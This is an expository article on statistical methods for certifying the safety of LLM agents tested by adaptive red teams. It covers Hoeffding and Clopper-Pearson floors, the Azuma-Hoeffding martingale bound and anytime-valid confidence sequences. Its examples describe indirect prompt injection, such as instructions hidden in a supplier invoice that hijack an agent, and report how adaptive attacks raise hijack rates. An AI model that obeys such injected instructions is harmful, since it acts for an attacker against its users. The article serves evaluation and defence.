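# Martingale Bounds and the Certification of LLM Agents Under Adaptive Red-Teaming

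## What it means to certify an agent that is attacked in rounds

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks. It takes instructions from a person, plans several steps ahead and acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Its mistakes can therefore do harm outside the conversation. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, note that an unsafe output may turn into a call to another program or a physical action. An attacker can try to cause such a mistake by hiding instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent will read, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. If the agent obeys those instructions, the attacker has hijacked it.

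Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. The red team may be a group of people, a search program or another LLM. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by self-play, which began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later produced much more complex attacks. In many exercises, the team works in rounds, running a batch of attacks, studying the results and using them to design the next batch. *ACEA* (2026), which sets attacking LLMs against defending ones, formalises the red team as a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next attack.

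Attacks designed for a particular system can succeed much more often than existing ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of an agent running on a late-2024 version of Anthropic's Claude. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the best one worked 81% of the time.

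Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent would like more from such an exercise than a raw percentage. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) argue in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* that individual failures and point estimates give no basis for comparing systems or setting a deployment threshold, but that a bound with a stated confidence does. The certificate discussed here is a floor, a number computed from the test results that the agent's success rate exceeds with 95% confidence. The confidence is a property of the method used to compute the floor. If many teams ran such exercises and used the same valid method, at most 5% of them would compute a floor above the true rate. This permitted error probability is called delta, and it is 0.05 in every example below. A ceiling is the corresponding upper bound.

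Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices, email and calendar. A red team tests it in a campaign of 10 rounds, each with 100 trials. For each trial, the team draws a fresh task from the kind of work the agent will do, never reusing an earlier one, and pairs it with one attack. The trial scores 1 if the agent does the job without obeying the attacker, and 0 otherwise. If the agent passes 970 of the 1,000 trials, what floor on its pass rate does that result support?

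### The floor when trials are independent

This is easy to answer if the team never looks at its results. Let it draw each attack at random from a fixed collection, so that the trials are independent and the agent has the same chance p of passing each one. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the probability that the observed rate overshoots p by e or more to exp(−2ne²), where n is the number of trials. Setting this equal to delta and solving for e gives the floor in one line:

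floor = observed rate − √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) )

For 1,000 trials the subtraction is 3.9 percentage points, so 970 passes give a floor of 93.1%. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (2004) covers bounded independent variables with different means, so the trials can have different success rates. The floor then applies to the average of those rates.

Hoeffding's bound subtracts the same 3.9 points whether the agent passes half the trials or all of them. The Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934, gives a higher floor when the agent passes nearly every trial, because it uses the binomial distribution directly. It computes, for each candidate success rate, the probability that an agent with that rate would pass at least as many trials as the tested agent did. The floor is the rate at which this probability equals delta. For 970 passes, the floor is just under 96%.

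*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a short proof of the bound for independent, identically distributed missions. The floor can exceed the true rate only if the number of passes lands in an upper tail whose probability is below delta. Statisticians call the method exact because this holds at every sample size and every true rate. However, Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that the coverage of exact intervals is never below the stated confidence level and is often above it, so they are wider than the best approximate intervals.

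If the agent passes every trial, the Clopper-Pearson floor has a closed form. An agent with success rate p passes n independent trials in a row with probability p^n, and setting that equal to delta gives a floor of delta^(1/n). With 299 passes and no failures, the floor is 99%. With 1,000 it is 99.7%, while Hoeffding's bound would give only 96.1%. The failure rate is at most about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this approximation to show that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes roughly three billion runs without a failure.

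In a test without an adversary, an LLM pipeline for writing engineering models passed all 604 cases, from which *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) computes a floor of 99.51% on the pass rate. Under attack, Anthropic's Opus 5 running as a browser agent suffered no successful hijack in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were independent draws from one population, the floor would be 97.7%, but that assumption is hard to justify when the attacker adapts.

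### What goes wrong in round 2

Now suppose the red team reads its results between rounds. Unknown to the team, the agent obeys instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice 30% of the time and fails 1% of the time under every other attack. Two of the 100 trials in round 1 happen to use an invoice, and the chance that the agent fails at least one of them is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. If it does, the team uses an invoice attack in every trial of round 2, and the agent passes about 70 of the 100. Otherwise, the team drops invoices and the agent passes about 99.

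Before the exercise starts, each trial in round 2 has an 84% chance of ending in a pass (0.51 × 0.70 + 0.49 × 0.99). But the number of passes in the round's 100 trials will be around 70 or around 99, and hardly ever near 84, as it usually would be with 100 independent tosses of an 84% coin. A tester who sees 99 passes and applies Clopper-Pearson gets a floor of 95.3%, well above 84%. The floor will be too high in nearly half of all campaigns, although delta allowed for this in only 5%.

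In the lucky campaigns, the agent faced attacks that it withstands 99% of the time, and 95.3% seems to be a good floor for that rate. But the floor then applies to a different quantity, one that depends on the attacks the team happened to choose after round 1.

Real attackers do gain from seeing the results of earlier attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) had LLM attackers target LLM defenders for up to 15 rounds, with the defender starting a fresh session each round so that it remembered nothing. Attackers won at most 1% of battles in round 1, but by round 15 they had won between 7.9% and 16.8%, depending on the defending model. Repeated attempts would produce some of that rise even without learning, so Jain and colleagues ran a control with 15 attempts in both arms. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles,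 while one without that history won none of 36. The control covers only three scenarios, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others, but chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference (p is about 0.00007). Because the defender kept no memory, the dependence between attempts must come from the attacker.

An agent's steps within a single run are also dependent, because each step builds on the ones before it. Bensalem and colleagues give this as a reason standard statistical guarantees do not carry over to agent traces. This dependence is less of a problem for a lower bound on task success, because the tester scores the whole task once, as a pass or a failure.

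The timing of the last round can depend on the data too. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), three runs had met a criterion computed from the attacks at round 12. The paper describes its intervals as "nominal", meaning that their actual confidence level may differ from the stated one.

### History, and a bet that stays fair

Part of the analysis for independent trials still holds when attacks adapt, but stating which part requires some definitions. The history before trial t, written F(t-1), is all the tasks, attacks, replies and scores the team has observed up to that point. The conditional success rate, p_t, is the probability that the agent passes trial t, given the history and the attack the team has chosen. In the invoice example, p_t is 0.70 throughout round 2 if an invoice worked in round 1, and 0.99 if none did. The draw of the fresh task is still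 random at that point, and so is the agent's behaviour, since an LLM can respond differently to the same input.

The third definition is easiest to explain with a bet. A gambler has a bag of bent coins and chooses which one to toss next after seeing all the earlier tosses. Before each toss, the house sells him a ticket that pays one dollar on heads, at a price equal to the chosen coin's chance of heads. For a 70% coin, the ticket costs 70 cents. The gambler gains 30 cents with probability 0.7 and loses 70 cents with probability 0.3, so his average profit is zero. A ticket for a 99% coin costs 99 cents, and the average profit is still zero. However he uses the past tosses to choose the next coin, his average profit on its ticket will be zero.

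The profit on one ticket, the outcome minus p_t, is a martingale difference, meaning that its expected value given the history is zero. The running total of these profits is a martingale.

A red team is in the gambler's position. It can lower p_t, perhaps by a lot, by choosing its attacks well, but it cannot make the scores systematically higher or lower than the p_t of the attacks it has chosen. In a real exercise nobody knows p_t, so nobody could price the tickets. The argument still holds because it only requires that a fair price exists.

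### Four different success rates

Once p_t can change from trial to trial, "the agent's success rate" could mean several things, so a certificate has to specify which one it covers.

The average success rate over the attacks run is the mean of p_t over all trials made. It is random because the attacks in round 2 depend on chance outcomes in round 1. Most readers will have seen its observed counterpart; *ACEA*, for example, reports the share of rounds in which the attacker achieved its objective.

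The success rate in the worst round run is the lowest of the agent's true average success rates across the ten rounds. The lowest observed score tends to underestimate it. If the agent's true rate were 97% in every round, the worst of ten rounds would still typically show 94 or 95 passes out of 100 by chance.

The campaign survival rate is the probability that the agent gets through a whole campaign without a failure. It is the relevant number if one failure is enough to leak the customer database.

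The worst-attack success rate, p*, is the lowest success rate for the agent that any attack in a stated attack class can force. The attack class is the set of attacks that the claim covers, for example every text that fits in an email to the agent. Attacks that nobody tried count towards p* as much as attacks in the test.

Two imaginary campaigns with the same average show how much these can differ. In the steady one, p_t is 97% in every round. In the sliding one, the red team learns, and p_t falls from 99% in rounds 1 to 6 to 98%, 97%, 95% and 86% in rounds 7 to 10.

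| Success rate | Steady campaign | Sliding campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the attacks run | 97% | 97% |
| Worst round run | 97% | 86% |
| Campaign survival, one task per round | 74% | 73% |
| Campaign survival, 100 tasks per round | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Worst attack (p*) | at most 97% | at most 86% |

The 74% is 0.97 to the tenth power. This calculation holds even if the tasks are not independent, as long as 97% is the agent's chance of passing each task given that it has passed all the earlier ones. The chance of survival depends heavily on the length of the campaign. To have a 74% chance of passing all 1,000 trials in the running example, the agent would need about a 99.97% chance of passing each one.

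Repetition alone can make an attack campaign more likely to succeed than a single attempt. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five hijacking goals, average attack success rose from 57% to 80%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants in a public competition made more than 250,000 attack attempts on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

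The average limits how bad the worst round can be. If ten equal rounds average 97%, no round can be below 70%, even if the other nine are perfect. But the average puts no lower limit on p*, and the gap between the two can be very large in practice. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested two defences that try to keep a model's attention on its user's request. Fixed attacks from a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

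There are four positions on how to certify an agent that is attacked in rounds. The first is that martingale bounds suffice, because the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives a valid lower bound on the agent's average success rate over the attacks run. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) presents this inequality as an extension of Hoeffding's result to martingales. The second position would replace it with sharper martingale tests, such as those *CELEUS* (2026) applies to LLM evaluation, which also let the tester stop at any time. In the third, Yeon and colleagues score each complete multi-round run as one pass-or-fail trial, which makes the trials independent again and changes the target to the share of runs the agent survives. The results of Nasr and colleagues favour the fourth and most sceptical position, that the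 attacks tested can give only an upper bound on the agent's success rate under the worst attack, since the next attack may always do better.

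## The case for Azuma-Hoeffding: a valid floor without independence

The appeal of the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality is that it gives a floor without any assumption about the attacker. The red team can be a group of people or a trained model. It can have a copy of the agent's weights, and it can spend a week on the results of round 1 before it starts round 2. Whatever it does, once it has chosen the next attack, the outcome minus p_t has an expected value of zero. The sum of 1,000 such differences is unlikely to be far from zero, and the inequality limits how unlikely. With probability at least 1 − delta,

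average of the p_t ≥ observed rate − √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) )

The margin is the same as the one Hoeffding's bound gives for independent trials, so 970 passes in 1,000 trials still give a floor of 93.1%, 3.9 points below the observed rate. Adapting the attacks does not widen the margin, but the floor now applies to the agent's average success rate over the attacks run.

The tester has to fix n and delta before starting and count every trial. The tester cannot stop as soon as the score looks good, although sharper martingale tests permit this. The inequality requires very little else. Even the agent can change during the exercise, because p_t is the chance that the agent, as it is at trial t, passes that trial.

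Bensalem and colleagues doubt that standard guarantees apply to agent traces. They list martingale bounds among the most applicable partial remedies because these bounds allow dependence within a sequence and do not require a stationary process. They add that nobody has yet extended such bounds to their own setting, where traces vary in length and several layers of safeguards each need a certificate. That setting is much more complex than an exercise that scores each task once.

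### Who proved it

Hoeffding's 1963 paper is mainly about independent variables. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* credits Kazuoki Azuma with the general martingale result. But *Hoeffding's inequality in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) points out that Hoeffding had already stated the martingale version at the end of Section 2 of his paper.

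In *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables*, Azuma (1967) studied how weighted sums of martingale differences behave as the number of terms goes to infinity. As an intermediate step, Azuma showed that if a martingale difference x never exceeds K in absolute value, then the expected value of exp(λx), given the history, is at most exp(λ²K²/2). The proof of the floor needs an inequality of this kind. Hoeffding's version is better for pass-or-fail scores, for a reason explained in the proof.

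### The proof

Let S be the sum of all the differences, which equals the number of passes minus the sum of the p_t. The floor is too high only if S reaches n times the margin e. With 1,000 trials and a margin of 0.0387, the number of passes would have to exceed the sum of the p_t by about 38.7. The proof has to show that this happens at most 5% of the time.

The proof uses exp(λS) instead of S, where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. This turns the sum S into a product with one factor per trial and exponentially magnifies large values of S.

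**One trial.** Once the team has chosen its attack, the difference is 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p, writing p for p_t. The expected value of that trial's factor is therefore

p·exp(λ(1 − p)) + (1 − p)·exp(−λp) ≤ exp(λ²/8)

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma. To prove it, we treat the logarithm of the left side as a function of λ. The function and its slope are both zero at λ = 0. Its second derivative has the form u(1 − u) for some u between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, the function is therefore at most λ²/8.

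The team's choice of attack can change p, but the right-hand side does not contain p, so the limit on the expected factor is the same whatever attack it chooses. For λ = 0.155, the value used below, the limit is 1.0030. In the invoice example, the expected factor is 1.0025 for the invoice attack, which the agent withstands 70% of the time, and 1.0001 for the attacks it withstands 99% of the time.

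Because an adaptive attacker can make the trials dependent, the proof can't assume that the expected value of the product exp(λS) equals the product of its factors' expected values. Instead, it handles the trials one at a time, starting with the last. Once the first n − 1 trials are over and the team has chosen its last attack, the earlier factors are known and can come outside the expectation. The last factor has an expected value of at most exp(λ²/8), whatever the history was. The expected value of the full product is therefore at most exp(λ²/8) times the expected value of the product of the first n − 1 factors. Repeating this step for each earlier trial shows that the expected value of exp(λS) is at most exp(nλ²/8).

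**From an expected value to a probability.** By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches a positive value c with probability at most its mean divided by c. If S reaches ne, then exp(λS) reaches exp(λne), so the probability that S reaches ne is at most exp(nλ²/8 − λne).

Every positive λ gives a valid bound on the probability, and λ = 4e gives the smallest, exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to delta and solving for e gives the margin in the formula above.

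With 1,000 trials, e is 0.0387 and λ is 0.155. The expected value of exp(λS) is at most 1.0030 to the power of 1,000, which is 20 (before rounding). If the agent passed 38.7 more trials than the sum of the p_t, exp(λS) would be 400. The probability of reaching 400 is therefore at most 20/400, or 5%, which equals delta.

Vovk proves the same bound as a fact about betting, without assuming any probabilities for the players' moves. In each round, a forecaster sets the price of a ticket, a sceptic decides how many to buy, and the outcome then determines what each ticket pays. All the players see each other's moves and can react to them. In the running example, the sceptic starts with one dollar and buys tickets at the price p_t, about one for every seven dollars he holds. He never goes into debt, and if the observed rate ends up 3.9 points or more above the average price, he has at least 20 dollars.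 In Vovk's framework, an event on which a player can multiply his money by 20 without risking debt has an upper probability of at most 1/20. This supports the claim that the tester needs no model of the red team, not even an assumption that it picks attacks at random or by a rule that somebody could write down.

### The factor of four

A tester who takes the inequality from a reference work can easily get a margin twice as wide as necessary. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* gives, as its main theorem, a version that requires a bound on the absolute value of each difference. The outcome minus p_t always lies between −1 and 1, so the tester uses 1 as the bound and gets a margin of √(2 ln(1/delta)/n). For 1,000 trials, that is 7.7 percentage points instead of 3.9.

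The resulting floor is valid but looser than necessary. A limit of 1 on the absolute value allows the difference to be anywhere in an interval of length 2, but for a given attack it can take only two values, 1 − p_t and −p_t, which are exactly 1 apart. If p_t is 0.99, for example, the difference is either 0.01 or −0.99. The number of trials needed for a given margin grows with the square of the interval's length, so doubling the length requires four times as many trials.

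The same book also gives a version based on the range, as does *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (2011). Even this version can mislead, because it uses fixed endpoints for each trial, and the endpoints here move. In round 2 of the invoice example, the difference can be as low as −0.99 or as high as 0.30, depending on which attacks the team has chosen, which is a range of 1.29. A tester who knows nothing about p_t would have to use −1 and 1, which gives the wide margin again. The solution is to let the endpoints depend on the history. Vovk explicitly allows the interval to change from round to round, as long as the sum of the squared lengths is known at the start. Here every length is 1, so the sum is n.

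Using a two-sided bound also lowers the floor, but by less. It limits the error in both directions and so uses ln(2/delta), while a floor requires only ln(1/delta). The table shows how much each choice lowers the floor for a team that sees 970 passes in 1,000 trials.

| Form of the inequality | Margin | Floor | Trials needed for a 3.9-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of 1, one-sided | 3.9 points | 93.1% | 1,000 |
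| Range of 1, two-sided | 4.3 points | 92.7% | about 1,230 |
| Absolute value up to 1, one-sided | 7.7 points | 89.3% | 4,000 |
| Absolute value up to 1, two-sided | 8.6 points | 88.4% | about 4,930 |

The best of these bounds can be improved for some agents but not for others. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* compares the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality with the central limit theorem for a fair coin and finds that the exponent is exact, so no better exponent is possible for an agent that passes about half its trials. The scores of an agent that passes 97% of its trials have about a ninth of the fair coin's variance, and sharper martingale tests use this lower variance to give tighter bounds.

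### How researchers have used it on LLM systems

Two recent papers apply the inequality to LLMs. Neither puts a floor on success under red-teaming, and the reasons are instructive.

*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors build up when an agent makes a series of tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting LLMs to tools and data. The paper gives each response a distortion score between 0 and 1 that combines missing or wrong facts with distance in meaning from a reference answer. Its theorem bounds how far the total distortion over T calls can exceed its expected value.

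Fan and colleagues use a running forecast of the final total as their martingale. Each new response changes the forecast, and the change could be very large if one early mistake could spoil everything after it. They therefore assume that a response's influence on later ones fades geometrically. In their main setting, this influence is multiplied by 0.7 with each call. Even in the worst case this assumption allows, a single response moves the forecast by at most 4.3, and the high-probability margin grows with the square root of T.

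For ten calls at 95% confidence, this margin is 33.5, although ten scores between 0 and 1 cannot add up to more than 10. Using the range instead of the absolute value would halve the margin, but it would still be too wide to be useful. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues replace the worst-case constant with a much smaller one calibrated to the assumed decay. In 50 chains of ten calls per model, total distortion averaged 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, against calibrated limits of 9.15 and 8.90. The standard deviations were below half a point, so staying under limits this close to the maximum is not much of a test.

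The more useful finding is that distortion rose steadily, by about 0.5 per call, in chains of up to 60 calls. It could not have grown exponentially, since each call adds at most 1. The evidence for fading influence is weaker than it looks, because the fitted decay rate of 0.68 to 0.71 is close to the dependence of 0.7 that the experimenters had built into the follow-up questions. The tools also returned fixed, cached answers, and nobody was attacking the agent.

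Assuming that influence fades would be a mistake in a red-team exercise. When the team in the invoice example discovers that the agent obeys instructions in invoices, it uses the discovery in every later trial, so one failure in round 1 changes all of round 2. Fan and colleagues need the assumption because they compare the final total with the total expected before the first call. The floor for a red-team exercise avoids it by comparing each score with p_t, which already takes the discovery into account.

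*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) studies how many queries an attacker needs. It measures, in bits, how much each reply reveals about something the attacker wants to learn, such as whether an attack will work. Its main theorem puts the minimum number of queries at log₂(1/ε) divided by the leak per query, where ε is the attacker's permitted chance of failure. The attacker may choose each query after seeing all the earlier replies. With ε at 5% and a leak of 0.1 bits per query, the formula gives about 43 queries.

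Kaneko and Baldwin use Azuma-Hoeffding in an appendix, not in this theorem, to argue that an attacker can come close to the minimum. The attacker adds up evidence from the replies until the total crosses a threshold, and the inequality turns the expected number of queries into a number that is sufficient with high probability. For this step, they assume that no single reply can carry extreme weight and that the replies are independent and identically distributed once the hidden property is fixed, even though the inequality is made for dependent data.

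In the experiments, on seven models and three kinds of attack, the number of queries adaptive attackers needed was nearly inversely proportional to the leak. The measured slopes on a log-log plot were between −0.97 and −1.03, where −1 would mean exact inverse proportionality. Attackers with a fixed list of queries showed no such pattern. An attack took about a thousand queries when the model revealed only its answers, and a few dozen when it also revealed its reasoning.

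These measurements support the scaling better than the theorem does, because the formula cannot hold in general. If one reply reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, the leak is one bit and a single query is enough, but the formula requires more than four at an ε of 5%. Even where the scaling holds, it describes only how many queries an attack needs. An agent's owner could use it to decide how many queries to allow or whether to hide the model's reasoning, but not to estimate the share of tasks the agent will complete.

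### A target that depends on the attacker

The most common complaint about the martingale floor is that the quantity it bounds is random. A different red team, or the same team on a different day, would have tried different attacks and produced a different average of the p_t. A regulator who asks how safe the agent is does not expect an answer that depends on what the testers happened to try. Cui (2026) warns in *The Statistical Compass* that a theorem "may stabilize the wrong object", a general warning that critics apply to the martingale floor.

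The invoice example supports the complaint. For round 2 alone, with 100 trials, the martingale margin is 12.2 points. If the team has dropped invoices, 99 passes give a floor of 86.8%. Like the earlier Clopper-Pearson floor, this is above the agent's 84% chance of passing before the exercise and is correct only for the attacks the team went on to use. If the team has found the invoice attack, about 70 passes give a floor of 57.8%.

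A defender of the inequality can reply that it describes the exercise that was run. It compares the number of passes with the sum of the p_t, where each p_t is the agent's chance of passing against an attack the team made. Similarly, an auditor's report covers one company's accounts, and it is no less valid because another company's accounts would be different.

The average over the attacks run also has a practical meaning. Suppose the agent starts every trial with no memory of earlier ones, and the team records its 1,000 attacks. If somebody replays those attacks against the same agent on new tasks, the expected pass rate is the average of the p_t. Nobody could know the list of attacks before the first exercise, but once it exists, the agent has a definite success rate against it, and the floor applies to that rate.

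The critic's complaint also applies to tests without adaptation. A team that draws its attacks from a fixed collection gets a floor for that collection, and somebody had to choose what went into it. If they chose poorly, drawing attacks independently does not make the result more relevant. In an adaptive exercise, people make some of these choices later and with better information.

The tester can also compute a floor for only some of the rounds, since an average that includes early rounds, when the team is still learning, can hide a weakness that it finds late. The inequality applies to any set of rounds that the tester names in advance, because the differences in those rounds still have an expected value of zero given the history. In the sliding campaign described earlier, where the agent's success rate falls to 86% in round 10, a tester who had planned a separate floor for that round and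 saw 86 passes would report a floor of 73.8%. A tester who wants to pick out a round after seeing the scores can divide delta by ten, which makes the floors for all ten rounds valid at once but widens each round's margin from 12.2 to 16.3 points.

This reply seems right, but it relies heavily on the description of the exercise. A team that sends the same useless attack 1,000 times and sees 1,000 passes gets a floor of 96.1%, which is correct for that attack. Another agent might face a very good team, pass 900 of 1,000 trials and get a floor of 86.1%. The two floors don't show which agent is safer. A buyer would also need to know who attacked each agent, what access and how much time they had, and which attacks they used.

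## The case for sharper martingale tests that allow stopping at any time

The Azuma-Hoeffding floor has two weaknesses unrelated to the attacker. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, and the margin is as wide for an agent that almost never fails as for one that fails half the time. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) keeps the martingale argument and removes both weaknesses. It constructs confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so a tester may check the floor after each trial, stop for any reason, or continue past the planned end.

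Red-team exercises often need the freedom to stop at any time. A team that finds a serious weakness in round 3 may want to stop so that the developers can fix it, and a developer who sees a good score may want to stop and release the agent.

### How repeated checks break a fixed-n floor

Suppose an agent passes each trial independently with probability 95%, and a tester wants to report a floor above 95%. Under the Clopper-Pearson bound, the tester can do so after 59 trials with no failures, 93 with at most one, 124 with at most two, or 153 with at most three. If the tester commits to one of these sample sizes, the chance of a false report is just under 5%.

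If the tester checks after 59 trials and continues to 93 when the score is not good enough, the chance of a false report rises to 7.5%. With all four checks it is 10.6%, because each check is another chance to get a good enough score by luck. A tester who never gives up is certain to get one eventually.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that a fixed-n bound gives a floor that is correct with 95% probability at each sample size separately, while a confidence sequence gives a 95% probability that the floor is correct at every sample size at once. With a fixed-n bound, the floor can be wrong in a different 5% of exercises at each sample size, so a tester who chooses when to stop can get a wrong floor more than 5% of the time.

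### Ville's inequality

The proof of the Azuma-Hoeffding floor ends with Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a quantity is large at one fixed time. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the same bound applies to the chance that a nonnegative supermartingale is ever large.

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value, given its history, is no larger than its current value. A gambler's wealth is a supermartingale if every bet he makes is fair or unfavorable. If he starts with one dollar and cannot go into debt, the chance that he ever has 20 dollars or more is at most 1/20, however long he plays.

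To see why, suppose he stops playing as soon as he has 20 dollars. Stopping is just another strategy, so his expected wealth at any later time is still at most one dollar. If he had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 dollars, his expected wealth would eventually exceed one dollar (20 × 0.05).

In *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) use Ville's inequality to strengthen about twenty published bounds, including Hoeffding's. They note that people commonly credit the inequality to Joseph Doob, although Doob acknowledged that Ville had it first.

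### Azuma-Hoeffding without a fixed sample size

The exponential process in the Azuma-Hoeffding proof already satisfies Ville's conditions. Let S_t be the number of passes in the first t trials minus the sum of their success rates. Each trial multiplies exp(λS_t) by a factor with an expected value of at most exp(λ²/8), so exp(λS_t − tλ²/8) is a supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, it stays below 1/delta forever with probability at least 1 − delta. Taking logarithms and dividing by λt gives a floor that holds for all t at once:

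average of the p_t so far ≥ observed rate − ln(1/delta)/(λt) − λ/8

The tester only has to fix λ in advance. To tune the floor for n0 trials, the tester sets λ to √(8 ln(1/delta)/n0), the same value as in the Azuma-Hoeffding proof. After n0 trials, the two subtracted terms are equal and add up to the Azuma-Hoeffding margin. With n0 at 1,000, 970 passes still give a floor of 93.1%, and the tester also gets a valid floor at every other sample size.

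The margin is wider than necessary when the exercise ends far from n0. After 4,000 trials it is 2.4 points, which is 25% wider than the 1.9 points available to a tester who had planned for 4,000. After 250 trials it is also 25% wider than it would be for a tester who had planned for 250. In a very long exercise the excess becomes serious, because the λ/8 term does not shrink as trials accumulate and the margin cannot fall below 1.9 points.

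A gambler can avoid this by dividing his first dollar among many values of λ. His total wealth is still a supermartingale, and some of the money is always on a value that suits the current sample size. Howard and colleagues give a formula for dividing the dollar according to a normal distribution. When tuned for 1,000 trials, the formula gives margins of about 4.4 points at 1,000 trials, 2.3 at 4,000 and 0.5 at 100,000. The fixed-n margins at those sample sizes are 3.9, 1.9 and 0.4.

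*Sharp Finite-Time Iterated-Logarithm Martingale Concentration* (2014) proves that no bound that allows stopping at any time can shrink quite as fast as a fixed-n bound, even for a fair coin. The extra factor grows like the square root of log log t, and log log t is only about 5.2 after 10^80 trials.

### When every trial passes

Sharper martingale tests are useful both because they allow stopping at any time and because the Azuma-Hoeffding floor is too low for a good agent. For 1,000 passes and no failures, a different martingale raises the floor from 96.1% to 99.7%. This matches the Clopper-Pearson floor without assuming independence.

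Suppose the gambler bets all his money on a pass in every trial. A ticket costs p_t, so a pass multiplies his wealth by 1/p_t and a failure leaves him with nothing. The expected multiplier is p_t × 1/p_t = 1, whatever attack the team has chosen. If the agent passes all n trials, the gambler's wealth is one divided by the product of the p_t.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the tester's wealth ever reaches 1/delta is at most delta. So with delta = 0.05, if every trial passes, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the product of the p_t exceeds 0.05.

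By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the average of n positive numbers is never below the nth root of their product, so the average of the p_t exceeds delta^(1/n). Independent trials give the same lower bound. After 299 passes with no failures, the bound is 99%, even if the red team redesigned its attack after every trial.

The product also gives a floor for the success rate in each round. Suppose every round has m trials on fresh tasks and the agent never fails. The p_t of the other rounds are at most one, so leaving them out cannot make the product smaller. The product for any single round therefore exceeds delta, and the average success rate in that round exceeds delta^(1/m). With 100 trials per round, the agent's average success rate was above 97.0% in every round, without dividing delta by the number of rounds. The Azuma-Hoeffding bound requires that division, and with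 ten rounds it would give a floor of only 83.7% for a perfect round.

This guarantee applies only to a campaign with no failures. If the agent fails once in round 3, the gambler is bankrupt, and the tester loses the floors for all later rounds as well.

### When some trials fail

To survive a failure, the gambler has to keep some money back. Let q_t = 1 − p_t be the chance of failure on trial t, and fix a positive λ before the exercise. Write c for 1 − exp(−λ). On each trial, his wealth is multiplied by

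1/(1 − c·q_t) after a pass, and exp(−λ)/(1 − c·q_t) after a failure.

The expected multiplier is again exactly one, because (1 − q_t) + q_t·exp(−λ) equals 1 − c·q_t. After n trials with F failures, his wealth is exp(−λF) divided by the product of the terms 1 − c·q_t. Ville's inequality keeps this below 1/delta with probability at least 1 − delta, so the product exceeds delta·exp(−λF). The average of the terms is at least the nth root of their product, and solving for the average q_t gives

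average failure rate < [1 − exp(−(ln(1/delta) + λF)/n)] / (1 − exp(−λ))

This holds for every n at once. If F is zero and λ grows without limit, it becomes the bound for a campaign with no failures.

For the running example, with 30 failures in 1,000 trials, the best λ is about 0.42. The average failure rate is then below 4.5%, so the floor is 95.5%. Azuma-Hoeffding gives 93.1%, and Clopper-Pearson, which requires independence, gives just under 96%. The tester has to choose λ before seeing the failures, but a poor guess lowers the floor only slightly, to 95.1% with λ at 0.2 or 94.9% with λ at 1.

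The formula also gives a simple stopping rule. With λ = 1, a tester who wants a 99% floor needs 473 trials without a failure, plus about 158 more for each failure. The tester can keep running trials until the results meet this rule, whereas stopping this way would invalidate a fixed-n bound. However, a clean run takes 473 trials instead of 299. To shorten a clean run while still allowing for failures, the tester can put half of the starting dollar on λ = 1 and half on the all-or-nothing bet. A clean run then takes 368 trials or fewer.

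No inequality can protect against stopping before the red team has learned how to beat the agent. In the sliding campaign described earlier, the agent passes 99% of trials in rounds 1 to 6 but only 86% in round 10. A developer who stops after round 6 with six failures in 600 trials can report a floor of 97.6% (with λ at 1). An anytime-valid bound keeps that floor correct for the attacks run so far, even if the developer stopped on a lucky score, but it doesn't account for attacks the team never had time to design.

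An older result, David Freedman's 1975 inequality, also gives a smaller margin when variance is low. It replaces the number of trials with the accumulated variance, which for pass-or-fail scores is the sum of p_t(1 − p_t). Over 1,000 trials, this sum is 29.1 for an agent with a steady 97% success rate and 250 for a fair coin. If the tester knew that the sum could not exceed 29.1, the inequality would give a margin of 1.4 points.

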